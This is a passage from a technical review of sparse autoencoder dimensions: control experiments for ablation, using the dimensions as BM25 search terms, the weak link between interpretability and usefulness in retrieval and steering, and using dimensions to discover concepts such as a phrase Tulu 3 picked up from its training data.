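The most important control is to change a different active dimension by the same amount, measured by distance moved if the atoms differ in length. For example, suppose that six of the top ten results are about safety. Setting "Industrial Safety" to zero leaves two, while setting other dimensions of similar strength to zero leaves five on average. Then three of the four lost results are due to the choice of dimension, since changing a similar dimension would lose one on average. A random direction is a weaker control, because in 1,024 dimensions it hardly overlaps with any document and so hardly changes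 the ranking. It is more useful if it overlaps with the query about as much as the real atom does and is named in the same way.

Someone who doesn't know which dimension changed should also rate the results for other properties, such as the type of document or its tone. Together, these checks need perhaps a hundred queries instead of four. The controls matter because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly frozen dictionaries worked about as well as fully trained ones for editing language models' answers.

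### Dimensions as search terms

Researchers can also test a sparse code by using it for a practical task. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) treated the dimensions as words in a search index. They trained an autoencoder on the token vectors of existing search models, with 32,768 dimensions and k = 16 for each token. They added up each dimension's values over a text, took the square root, and passed the result to BM25, a classic formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. In BM25, rare words count for more, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before.

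The table shows the average nDCG@10 over 15 search datasets. This score is 1 if the most relevant documents are at the top in the right order.

| Search model | Its own scoring | Its dimensions as search terms |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, not trained for search | not tested | 0.245 |
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 with ordinary words scored 0.419. For the two models that normally compress a text into one vector, the sparse dimensions did at least as well as the model's own scoring, although the autoencoder had no training in search. For GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, the sparse code lost some accuracy. BERT went through the same procedure and scored low, so the good results depend on what the other models learned from training for search.

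The largest gain was on LIMIT, a benchmark that is easy for word matching but very hard for single-vector retrieval. Contriever's top 20 results included 3% of the relevant documents with its own scoring and 51% with sparse dimensions. Matching on ordinary words retrieved 95%. The token vectors evidently contained details that pooling had obscured.

Park, Kim and Ko built a similar search system from sparse codes of pooled vectors, and it was less accurate than SimLM, the model it came from. On MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.411 for SimLM's dense vectors, 0.368 for the sparse code with k = 128, 0.343 for the one with k = 32 and 0.183 for ordinary BM25. The code with k = 128 also did fairly well on the 988 queries for which BM25 did not find the right passage among its first 1,000 results, scoring 0.143 compared with 0.185 for SimLM.

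Clavié and colleagues object that this loss of accuracy is substantial, and that Park, Kim and Ko trained and tested on the same collection, which should have made the task easier. Pooling may not explain the whole difference, because the search models and autoencoders also differ. On MS MARCO alone, Clavié and colleagues' gains are also small or absent, with Contriever rising from 0.359 to 0.366 and Nomic falling from 0.424 to 0.417.

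### Why useful dimensions need not be readable

A search system doesn't use the dimensions' labels. It only needs a query and its relevant documents to activate the same dimensions, and other documents to activate different ones. One of Park, Kim and Ko's dimensions combines the seasons with women's names. A reader would call it confused, but it still helps with a query about autumn as long as other active dimensions, such as one for October weather, rule out documents that match only on women's names. Shin and Kim's dimension for the phrase "there is" is easy to label but nearly useless for search.

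Greater sparsity can make dimensions easier to interpret but search results worse. Park, Kim and Ko's sparsest code did best on the intruder test but worst in search, probably because fewer active dimensions (a smaller k) leave less room for the details that distinguish one relevant passage from another.

Clavié and colleagues' dimensions seem interpretable as well as useful. Gemini 3 Pro sorted them into types, and a manual check of 500 of them found no disagreement. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", about 10% to a narrow concept, such as buying, and most of the rest to a broad topic, such as archaeology. But sorting a dimension into a type is much easier than predicting where it will be active, so these results don't show how accurately each one could be named.

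The weak association that Wang and colleagues found between interpretability and usefulness concerns a different use, steering what language models write. For the steering score, they strengthened one dimension at a time while the model answered a request. A judge rated whether the answer contained the named concept, followed the request and read fluently. They ranked their 90 autoencoders by this score and by interpretability, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which without ties is

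$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active dimensions per token, and disappeared among those with 520 or more.

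Wang and colleagues then selected the dimensions that most changed the model's confidence about the next word, which more than doubled the average steering score for all three language models they used. The improvement was unrelated to interpretability, with a coefficient of −0.07. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective dimensions. But the coefficient compares interpretability with the percentage improvement, and an autoencoder that steered badly at first has more room to improve. The scores are also averages over each autoencoder, so we can't tell from them whether an interpretable dimension steers better or worse than an uninterpretable one in the same autoencoder.

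Readable names matter more when the purpose is to discover new concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders have mostly disappointed on tasks where the concept is known beforehand. They cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers on sparse codes did no better than classifiers on the original vectors. This is to be expected, because a code that rebuilds a vector imperfectly can't contain more information than the vector. But unlike a classifier for a known concept, a list of named dimensions can suggest a concept that nobody has thought of.

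Such a suggestion can be valuable even if the dimension is unreliable. Suppose a dimension called "protests" is active more often on news headlines that people click. Researchers can then label the headlines for protests directly and use those labels, instead of the dimension, to test whether headlines about protests get more clicks. If the dimension misses half of the headlines about protests, the new labels will include them.

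Jiang and colleagues found that in the data used to train the language model Tulu 3, dimensions for mathematics, lists and formulas in the requests tended to occur together with a dimension for "hope" in the answers. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the instructions for generating the mathematical answers required. They then wrote new requests and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, sometimes even in answers about programming, while a comparable Llama model never used it. Once they knew the phrase, they could search the answers for it without using the sparse code.
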